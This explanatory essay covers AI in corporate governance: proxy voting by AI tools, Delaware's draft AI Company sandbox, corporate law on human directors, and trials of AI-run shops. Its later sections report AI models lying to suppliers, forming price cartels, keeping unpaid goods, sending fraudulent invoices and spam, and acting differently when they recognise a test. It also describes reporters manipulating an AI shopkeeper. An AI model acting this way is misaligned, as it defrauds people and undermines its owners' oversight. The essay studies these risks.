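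On 2 December 2026, the SEC confirmed in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* that an index fund and its manager can agree that the manager won't vote at all, even on mergers and contested elections. They can also agree that the manager will only abstain, which helps a meeting reach its quorum, the minimum number of shares that must take part. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), the guidance also accepts mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

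Mirror voting would have changed the outcome of only 12 of those 645,000 votes, and none of them was an election of directors. If index funds had not voted, 1,996 outcomes would have changed. These figures assume that other shareholders would have voted the same way, but they might have voted differently if they had known that index funds would copy them.

Mirror voting by index funds also gives other shareholders' votes more weight. Suppose index funds hold 30% of a company, and half of the remaining shares are voted as an AI model recommends. The model's recommendations then determine 35% of the votes. If the index funds mirror the other shareholders, that share rises to 50%, although nobody at those funds has chosen to use the model.

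### How AI models vote

Lee and Souther gave Llama 3.3, an AI model from Meta, the text of 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, including the proposer's case and the company's reply, and had it answer "For" or "Against" on each. Its answers matched ISS's recommendations 72% of the time. On the 4,566 proposals covered by a published ISS guideline, giving the model that guideline raised agreement to 75%.

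ISS supported 74% of the proposals, so answering "For" every time would have matched ISS more often than the model did without guidelines. The published counts imply that the model agreed with only about a fifth of ISS's recommendations to vote against a proposal. The model dates from 2024, and current models would probably follow the guidelines better.

A model can agree with ISS and still be wrong, however. The model's recommendations helped predict how shareholders voted even after Lee and Souther accounted for ISS's own. When the model applied ISS's guidelines and supported a proposal, ISS was more likely to oppose it if the company had hired a governance consultant. This might mean that companies can influence ISS, which also sells them consulting services, though Lee and Souther stress that they can't establish the cause. Using an AI model might not remove this conflict of interest,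 because its developer could also have consulting clients to please.

Chatbots have supported management far less often than the proxy adviser ISS. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity about contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. On average, the chatbots supported management in 37% of the contests, compared with 56% for ISS. Management won 59%. The researchers also repeated the same question at different times and places, and a chatbot changed its recommendation at least once in 38% of the contests.

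More than half of the chatbots' answers cited the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis, so an investor who replaced a proxy adviser with a chatbot might still be following the adviser. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources cited. The researchers work for Kekst CNC, a consultancy that sells advice on corporate communications and would benefit if companies believed that press releases sway AI. Still, a voter that relies on press releases is easier to manipulate than one that investigates for itself.

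In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past votes to predict how a company's share price would move if a proposal passed or failed. The model recommends whichever outcome it predicts will be better for the price, without reading any arguments. In fairly close votes from 2020 to 2024, returns over the three days around the meeting were about one percentage point higher when the outcome matched the model's advice. Its advantage over ISS was not statistically significant in the widest group of votes they tested, so the benefit may be limited to the closest votes.

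### Software on both sides of the vote

AI could let savers express preferences that voting-choice menus don't cover. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that each saver train an AI representative by answering questions about what she wants. It would estimate how likely she is to support each proposal, and the fund would add up these estimates, weighted by the money each saver has invested. The representative might also predict how she would vote if she had time to study the matter. The nurse could tell it that she accepts lower returns from companies whose boards can still overrule their AI, an option no standard menu is likely to offer.

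The fund would also have to decide how to cast its combined votes. If savers holding 51% of its money favoured the dissident at the robot maker, the fund could split its votes 51 to 49 or give him all of them. Splitting the votes represents the minority too, but gives savers much less power to remove a board.

Fulay and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on savers, and they warn that AI may predict some groups' views less accurately than others'. They also worry that people would pay even less attention to companies once software voted for them. There is reason for this worry, because if studying a vote isn't worth the nurse's time, checking whether the software voted as she would have wished isn't either.

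An AI-run company could take advantage of this, because its management system would write the documents that shareholders' AI tools read. If it had access to the same models, it could test thousands of drafts on them and publish the one that won the most support, all without making a false statement. Estin and colleagues already advise companies to treat each chatbot as a proxy adviser with its own tendencies. Companies that make AI would have a further advantage, because an investor who asks Gemini how to vote at Alphabet is consulting an Alphabet product.

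Even a voting tool that nobody had manipulated could weaken human control. If an investor told it to maximise the share price, it might vote out a board that paid experienced managers to stay in case the AI needed correcting. An investor who wanted to keep those managers would have to tell the tool how much profit to give up for them, and a fund that has promised its savers the highest possible return might not feel free to give up any.

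## Whether the law requires a human in charge

An AI tool can decide how a fund votes on a company's directors, but it can't become a director of a Delaware corporation. Under Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a corporation's board manages its business or directs those who do, and every director must be a natural person, the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are all Delaware corporations, so none of them could give Claude or ChatGPT a board seat. British law is looser, since the Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person and allows the rest to be companies.

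Parliament made this rule with shell companies in mind. It wanted an identifiable person to answer for a company that other companies directed. The rule suits that purpose because a court can find the person and disqualify them, but it doesn't require the person to do any of the thinking behind the company's decisions.

Delaware's rule has two gaps. It covers directors but not officers such as the chief executive, although the statute seems to assume that a "person" holds each office. A corporation's charter can also give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". Software is not a legal person, so a charter couldn't name an AI system, but it could perhaps name a company that an AI system runs. A court would have to decide whether that was allowed.

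### What a board may hand over

A board can delegate nearly all of its work. Officers can run the business day to day, and committees of directors can exercise most of the board's powers. A few decisions stay with the full board, such as recommending a merger to shareholders.

Directors can't bind themselves by contract to follow someone else's judgement. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected an agreement that required some of an oil company's directors to vote as instructed by agents for a group of shareholders, or by an arbitrator if the agents disagreed. A contract that bound a board to accept an AI's recommendations would probably fail for the same reason. But directors who choose to accept every recommendation haven't promised anything, and can truthfully say they were free to refuse.

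A board can also make it expensive for itself to intervene. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract entitled him to a large payment if he decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated their authority, but Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed because business decisions often limit what a board can do later. By this reasoning, a board could probably sign a ten-year contract with an AI supplier, with a large cancellation fee, and still legally be managing the company.

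The directors must still supervise. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware's courts have expected them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports problems to the board, and to respond to warnings. Three people died in 2015 after products from the ice-cream maker Blue Bell spread listeria. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that received a monthly safety report from its AI managers would be in a much better legal position than Blue Bell's, even if no director could tell whether the report was accurate.

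After the trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million and ruined Barings Bank, an English court disqualified three of the bank's senior executives from serving as directors. It held in 1999 that directors may delegate work and trust the people below them, but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise what they have delegated. Directors who could no longer follow their AI managers' work would find this standard hard to meet, but courts usually apply it only after something has gone badly wrong.

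American directors rarely have to pay damages for carelessness. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without studying what it was worth. The following year, the state's legislature let corporations excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large ones have done so. Directors remain liable for disloyalty and bad faith, which includes knowingly ignoring their duties. A director who never opened the AI's proposals would therefore risk liability, but one who skimmed and approved them probably would not.

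The law gives boards a reason to receive an AI's analysis through a human officer. Directors are protected when they rely in good faith on their officers, but that protection may not extend to relying on an AI system, which is neither an employee nor obviously an expert "person". If an officer presents the AI's analysis as her own, the directors are probably protected. The company then has a legal reason to employ her, even if she could not have produced the analysis or found a mistake in it.

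British law tries to hold people responsible if they run a company from behind its board. A "shadow director" is a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, and who can owe duties to the company. An AI that a board always obeyed would otherwise fit this definition, but it isn't a person. The directors would still be responsible for the company's decisions, even if the AI was making them in practice.

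### Companies with no human members

Many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs) rather than corporations. An LLC has members instead of shareholders and needs no board, and the members write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern showed how someone might use this freedom to put software in charge of a company with no people in it at all:

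1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers money and other property to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The company would then own the property and the software would decide how to use it. This arrangement depends on the fourth step. The model statute that Bayern analysed, which a number of states have adopted, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. But Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute doesn't list it among the provisions that an agreement can't change. Delaware's LLC law is stricter, since a company that has lost its last member must generally admit a new one or dissolve.

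The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. LoPucki's "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of legal entity in most countries, and that such entities would do best in crime because there would be nobody to imprison. LoPucki was less confident than Hans Moravec that states could punish such companies, because an entity can move to another jurisdiction and governments usually don't know who controls the entities they register.

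Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept this. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, and legislators presumably didn't intend the rules on empty companies to create companies that nobody owns. A judge could treat the company as dissolved. This objection seems strong, but a judge would consider the question only if somebody sued, and a profitable company that paid its bills might not give anyone a reason to sue.

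Registries are less likely to stop a company from operating without a human in charge. They usually record a company's name and an address for legal papers, without asking who makes its decisions. The US Treasury briefly required most small companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 it exempted those formed in the United States. Banks are a bigger obstacle, because they generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. A company could avoid banks by using only cryptocurrency, but it would lose most suppliers and customers.

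Bayern's method also requires somebody to give a company away. Competition rewards owners for letting software run a business, but not for giving up the profits. An owner can skip the fourth step and still get nearly all the advantages of the first three. The company then has a human member who does nothing, which the law allows.

Wyoming deliberately changed its company law to let software manage a company. A 2021 statute recognised decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that make decisions and hold money through programs on a blockchain, as a kind of LLC. They could be "algorithmically managed", with authority resting in the program, but people had to be able to update the program, and an organisation that did nothing for a year would dissolve. In 2022 the legislature narrowed this slightly, giving management either to the members or to the members together with the program.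 These programs mostly count votes and release funds according to fixed rules, so we can learn little from them about an AI that makes its own plans. The requirement that people can change the software would matter much more for such an AI.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), several states have laws on businesses that run on blockchain software, but Delaware's plan stands out because it would let AI agents serve as managers. The state announced a "sandbox", a supervised trial with some rules relaxed, in July 2025 and encouraged companies to take part (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). GovTech reports that lawmakers had told the state's AI Commission to design it with the Secretary of State. The result is a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6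 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026).

The draft bill would create a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company or AIC, which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Section 141 requires people to direct a corporation, but an AIC's manager has to be an AI agent, which the bill defines as software that makes decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". People may manage an AIC only in an emergency. If it loses its agent, its owner must run the business until a new one is appointed, which must happen within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an agent.

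Each AIC has a single owner, called its member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who are promoting the plan, describe the member as "a person or an entity", and the bill's chapter on AICs allows the member to be human. But the rules for entering the trial, which take precedence, admit only entities formed in Delaware, so during the trial the owner of every AIC would be another company or a trust. The member must give the AIC's registered agent the name of an individual who can act for the AIC. The draft doesn't limit how many AICs that individual may represent.

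An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, which seems to prevent the chains of AI-run companies that Scott Alexander imagined. But the draft doesn't clearly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC, though the officials in charge could refuse to admit it. The draft does close the gap that Bayern found, by requiring an AIC without a member to dissolve even if its operating agreement provides otherwise.

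A committee would decide who takes part. It has ten voting members, including the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor appoints four of the others and the Secretary of State appoints two. Since the governor also appoints the Secretary of State, at least seven of the ten owe their places to the governor directly or indirectly, and six votes are enough to act. Applicants have to show all of the following, among other things:

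- They have enough capital, and the AIC will too.
- They have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the AI agent when the trial ends, or earlier if officials order it.
- They have a plan for winding down the test and meeting any obligations that outlast it.

The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and nobody can appeal against its decision in court. It may exempt an applicant from particular state regulations or licences if the agency responsible agrees. The programme would last 30 months, and each test at most 24 months. The Secretary of State could suspend a company at once and order it dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to think it was breaking the law, straying from its approved purpose or harming the state's residents.

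The trial is narrower than most coverage suggests. Participants may test their AICs only with counterparties, which must be entities rather than individuals. A shop run by an AI agent, like one now operating in San Francisco, apparently couldn't take part if it sold to ordinary customers. The drafters may not have intended this exclusion, since they also require participants to obey consumer protection law.

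### What the owner of an AIC could do

The member of an AIC would have two of the three parts of control directly and the third only indirectly. The member can set the company's aims, because it writes the statement of purpose and can amend it at any time. It can replace the manager, because the manager is defined as the agent the member designates. It can also change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", which gives it more power over its manager than most shareholders have had over a chief executive. Such a change requires amending the operating agreement only if it would make the summary there wrong.

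Overruling a particular decision is harder. The draft puts the agent in charge of managing the business, and the member can't sign contracts for the company merely by being the member. A member who disliked one deal could alter the agent, rewrite the rules it has to follow, or dissolve the company, all of which are drastic ways to stop a single purchase. A sensible member would write into the operating agreement that large deals need the member's approval. The draft seems to allow this, although every such clause makes the company less like the autonomous business that the trial is supposed to test.

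Owners could also sign away some of their protection. The draft lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not vary, but the list does not include the owner's rights to dissolve the company at will and to inspect its records. An owner might give up the right to dissolve the company to reassure a lender or a big customer that the business would continue. The owner would still need the technical ability to shut the agent down at the end of the trial, but would no longer have the legal right to close the company at will.

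The agent must keep a signed record of everything it does, which the member can normally read in full. This is more than a board gets from human managers. But if an agent took 1,000 actions a day and each took a minute to read, the owner's representative would need almost 17 hours a day to keep up, so she would probably ask another AI to summarise them. The owner would have formal authority over the whole business but real authority only over the parts that somebody had examined.

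### Who pays when the agent does harm

The main reason to form an AIC is that it protects its owner from liability. The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that this would attract companies, and compared it to the protection any LLC gives. Under the draft, the owner, called the member, doesn't owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. It also isn't liable on the ground that the AIC was its agent or instrument, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time.

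The member's liability shield has exceptions. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, and "wilful" includes conduct it should have known was illegal. It is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. The company itself couldn't plead that software has no intentions, because the draft presumes that an agent intended any result a prudent person would have foreseen. The draft also presumes that the company knows whatever its agent knows or can work out from its training.

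The rules on capital may weaken the shield much more than these exceptions do. An AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. The member, who owns the AIC, must add money whenever it is needed to meet this requirement, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $1 million, and an AIC with $3 million in assets and no debts causes an accident for which a court awards $10 million. The AIC would then need more than $11 million in assets, so the draft, read literally, would make the member add more than $8 million because of the accident.

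A court might avoid this result by pointing to the general rule that the AIC's debts are its own. The member could also be a company with few assets other than the AIC. It must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to maintain that capital, and its own shareholders have the usual limited liability. The law professor Andrew Baker called the shield excessively generous and said its justification wasn't sufficiently developed, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Whether the shield is too generous depends mainly on how courts would interpret the duty to add capital and on how wealthy the members are.

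The draft also gives the member fiduciary duties towards the AIC. It is unclear who would enforce them, because until a court appoints someone else to wind up the AIC, only the member may sue in its name to protect its rights.

### The case for the bill and the case against

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that AI agents will run businesses whether or not the law is ready. Several states' laws do not clearly prevent this now. If the United States offers such businesses no recognised legal form, they expect the activity to move offshore and to "anonymous infrastructure" that no court can reach. A recognised form would give injured people a defined company to sue, with money set aside, and testing this form first would give legislators evidence before they decide on permanent rules.

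Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the proposal comes from the official who would run it and the founder whose firm helped design it. This is a reason to examine their claims closely, but not to reject them.

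Their best point is that the alternative to an AIC may be an ordinary LLC that follows an AI's instructions without telling anyone. An AIC has to put its status in its name, tell its business partners that the test is temporary and that the state doesn't endorse it, and keep records that officials can inspect. But a business that wanted to avoid attention could still use an ordinary LLC, so the companies that volunteered would probably be among the more careful. Thirty months of good behaviour from them would be weak evidence about the rest.

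The public might not see much of the evidence either. Records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report but could keep the supporting documents confidential.

The state is unsure what it would be testing. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", then added that he didn't think a company would do that in practice. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, couldn't predict which regulations applicants would want to escape and said, "We'll find out when people apply." A trial is partly meant to answer such questions, but the committee would have to judge the risks of each application before the trial could answer them, normally within 30 days.

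On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting such state programmes, TechSpot reports. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, his committee cited a potential for harm and a lack of transparency. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

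As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature. Its supporters expect it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house, because it would impose a tax and fees. It would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

### Bans on AI officers and directors

Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare that AI systems are not legal persons and forbid them from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company. It would also make owners and users responsible for harm their AI systems cause. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, but those laws don't address who may manage a company.

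A ban like Ohio's usefully settles who is responsible, but it does little to settle who makes the decisions. A company could comply by appointing a person who approves everything the AI proposes, and it would then look like any other company. Under Delaware's plan, the public would at least know from the company's name that an AI was in charge. A ban on AI managers might keep more people in management jobs, or it might only make it harder to detect when no person is really managing a company.

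Some of the bill's critics share its aims. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, which a LessWrong contributor sent to the members of the House committee considering the bill, argues that state laws on legal personhood are a misguided way to prevent liability shields and likely to do more harm than good. It addresses both people who worry about gradual disempowerment and people who want AI to advance faster.

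A state's ban would also generally not cover the management of companies registered in other states. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs, such as who may sit on its board. A company with all its factories in Ohio can therefore choose Delaware's rules on management by registering there. Ohio could still apply its own law on accidents and pollution to what the company did in Ohio, and this may influence how carefully people supervise the company more effectively than a ban would.

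### Giving AI agents something to lose

*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", which resembles Delaware's AIC but has a different purpose. The paper begins with the problem of finding out which AI did something. Suppose a person asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models, and one of these systems decides to use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility.

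An A-corp would own property and make contracts in its own name, and identifiable people would have to own it. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. An action without the certificate would have no legal effect on the company. Investigators could therefore trace any valid action to the owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Delaware's draft has no equivalent of the certificate, and if an AI manager consisted of thousands of changing copies, it could be hard to tell which software the member had designated.

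The second, more ambitious part of the proposal relies on AI systems needing money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. An A-corp's managers would lose both if the company had to pay damages, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it, and to keep out other AI systems with different goals. A-corps that chose their subordinate systems badly would waste resources and fail. Each surviving company would behave like a single agent with consistent aims.

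But those aims would mostly be the AI managers' own. *How to Count AIs* expects a successful A-corp's goals to generally match those of its senior AI systems, and relies on lawsuits and fines to keep its behaviour acceptable. This might protect the public reasonably well from fraud and accidents, but the owners would face something close to the loss of control that Gardiner Means found in large corporations. They would still hold the certificate at the start, so their control would depend largely on whether they could take the certificate back from a manager that had spent years learning to protect the company's resources.

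The paper leaves this kind of disempowerment for politics to address, but that is a weaker answer if the owners' political influence depends on companies they no longer direct.

### How competition between states could loosen the rules

Companies can choose among the states' rules, and states earn money when companies choose them. Delaware is the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn. Taxes and fees on the companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, Spotlight Delaware reports. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, so 100,000 of them would add $100 million, or about 5% of what Delaware now collects from companies. Software could form and run that many companies far faster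 than people can.

Large American corporations favoured New Jersey as their legal home until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson had the state tighten its laws against monopolies. Companies moved to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, more permissive rules, and they didn't return after New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions. A state that required human managers when its neighbours didn't could lose companies in the same way.

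Delaware now competes with other states for incorporations. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package in January 2024, he urged companies to leave, and both SpaceX and Tesla reincorporated in Texas that year. In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to make it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling shareholder. Because Delaware is defending its incorporation business, it has a reason to use the sandbox to attract AI companies before Texas or Wyoming does. When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote in April 2026 that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, Governor Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the project.

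Legal scholars have disagreed for half a century about whether this competition is harmful. William Cary, a former SEC chairman, argued in 1974 that states were racing to the bottom by offering managers whatever they wanted. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers had a reason to choose good ones. Winter's argument is strongest when a bad rule harms shareholders. It is weaker for AI managers, because investors may be glad to own a company that earns more without people, while the harm from losing human control would fall largely on everyone else.

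Delaware would set the rule but bear very little of that cost. It has about 0.3% of the American population, so if AI-run companies registered there did harm evenly across the country, its residents would suffer about that share of the damage, while the state collected all of the fees. The trial limits the problem by admitting AICs only to Delaware's market. But the committee could make agreements with other states and foreign regulators to let the companies operate elsewhere, and Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the tests go well.

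LoPucki thought that this kind of competition, combined with the ease of moving a company, would make it nearly impossible for any one government to control entities run by algorithms. But a determined national government has more power than he thought, because a company that wants American customers, bank accounts or investors can't escape American law by registering on an island. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's warning about offshore companies is most convincing for purely digital businesses, since a robot maker has factories that a court can find.

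Congress could end the competition between states by setting a national minimum, as Comer hinted in the letter that it might. It has already done part of this for companies that sell shares to the public. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts personally, and they can be imprisoned for knowingly certifying false ones. No state can waive that requirement, so a large listed AI company would need at least two people who could be prosecuted over its accounts, even if Delaware abolished the natural-person rule. But these officers certify the accounts and the controls behind them, and could do so honestly without having any part in choosing the company's strategy.

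## How much management AI has taken over so far

Companies can already put an AI in charge of a business without waiting for Delaware's bill. Since 2025 several have done so with vending machines, a shop, a café and some small software firms, while people kept the legal responsibility. These businesses are tiny compared with a robot maker, but they give the first direct evidence of which decisions an AI manager can make and what people still have to do.

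### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic ran one of the first of these trials in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety company. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

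The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed within days. Anthropic said it wouldn't hire Claudius, but still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, because in some cases they would only have to match people's performance at a lower cost.

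The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models took over, the shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

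People also had to step in when Claudius made mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, a type of contract American law has banned since 1958, until an employee warned it. It tried to hire another employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote, it announced that an employee had become its chief executive, and the people running the trial had to take back control. They could do this easily because they understood the whole business and nothing important depended on it. Neither would be true of a large company that AI had managed for years.

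Customers who set out to cheat it did much more damage. Anthropic gave the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, with $1,000 to start. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters had manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

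### A shop with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease, gave $100,000 and a company card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to open the shop and make a profit. Luna picked the books, candles and games on sale, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). But it failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day, SFist (2026) reports.

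By August the shop's balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Some of the money presumably went on fitting out and stocking the shop, and the founders of Andon Labs had said from the start that they didn't expect it to be lucrative. Their café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and running the AI often costs as much as the café takes in, or more, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) recounts that in its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, but the eggs would probably have exploded in it.

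In August Luna became the first AI manager known to have fired a human employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The conversation logs show that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and that people at Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning, then recommended dismissal. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the company's founders thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

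The AI officially made the recommendation, but people decided when to raise the issue and whether to act on it, so they had most of the real authority. This is almost the reverse of a board that rubber-stamps an AI's proposals. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so Luna can't stop anyone's wages on its own.

Luna has more real authority over routine business. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's blog, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and staff schedules, mostly without human input. According to the post, Luna turns to "the Board", apparently its overseers at Andon Labs, when a tool breaks or a strategic question is unclear. This is weak evidence because it is an agent's own account of its independence, published by the shop it is promoting. Still, the division of authority it describes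 is close to the one between the managers and board of an ordinary company.

### Whether AI managers make money

Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. It has to find suppliers, haggle by email, pay a daily fee of $2 and cope with late deliveries, dishonest wholesalers and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results from September:

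| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when competing with other models |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

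Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model made about a quarter of that. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach the human estimate.

AI managers are much cheaper than a person on this test, but a person's better decisions are worth far more than the saving on wages. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. A person who spent an hour a day on the machine at $20 an hour would cost $7,300. After paying that person, an owner would still have over $55,000, almost four times what she would have with either model.

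The results give mixed support to Dan Hendrycks's prediction that competition will favour AI systems that break the rules. The model that earned the most never lied. But GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much for an eighth of the running cost. An owner who saw only the accounts might well choose it without learning how it treated suppliers. Developers can at least partly change this behaviour. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against other models, while its successor considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

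Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A low score might therefore understate what a model could do in a real business, and good conduct in a test might not carry over to a real business.

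### Real customers

AI managers have done worse when they had to find real customers. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five companies, with $1,000 per company and no human help. Each company had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and could create more agents to do its work. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required each company to deliver, within 24 hours, a product that customers couldn't simply get from a chatbot.

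All 15 companies in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money over 77 hours. Their individual results add up to a loss of $2,742 out of $15,000. Claude's companies, which sold things such as same-day funeral programmes, made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 each. Gemini's lost an average of $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

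Few people could build a profitable company from nothing in three days either, so these losses are weak evidence about how AI would manage an established one. Bottleneck Labs, which tests AI agents, ran a trial closer to that, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the trial had lost $447. The agent was good at improving the app's code but couldn't find a way to reach customers.

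Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. After email providers blocked its messages, one model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done. People voided the invoices immediately. Another model, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Such an open-ended instruction leaves an owner relying on the AI's own aims, and in this test the AI broke the law while trying to make money.

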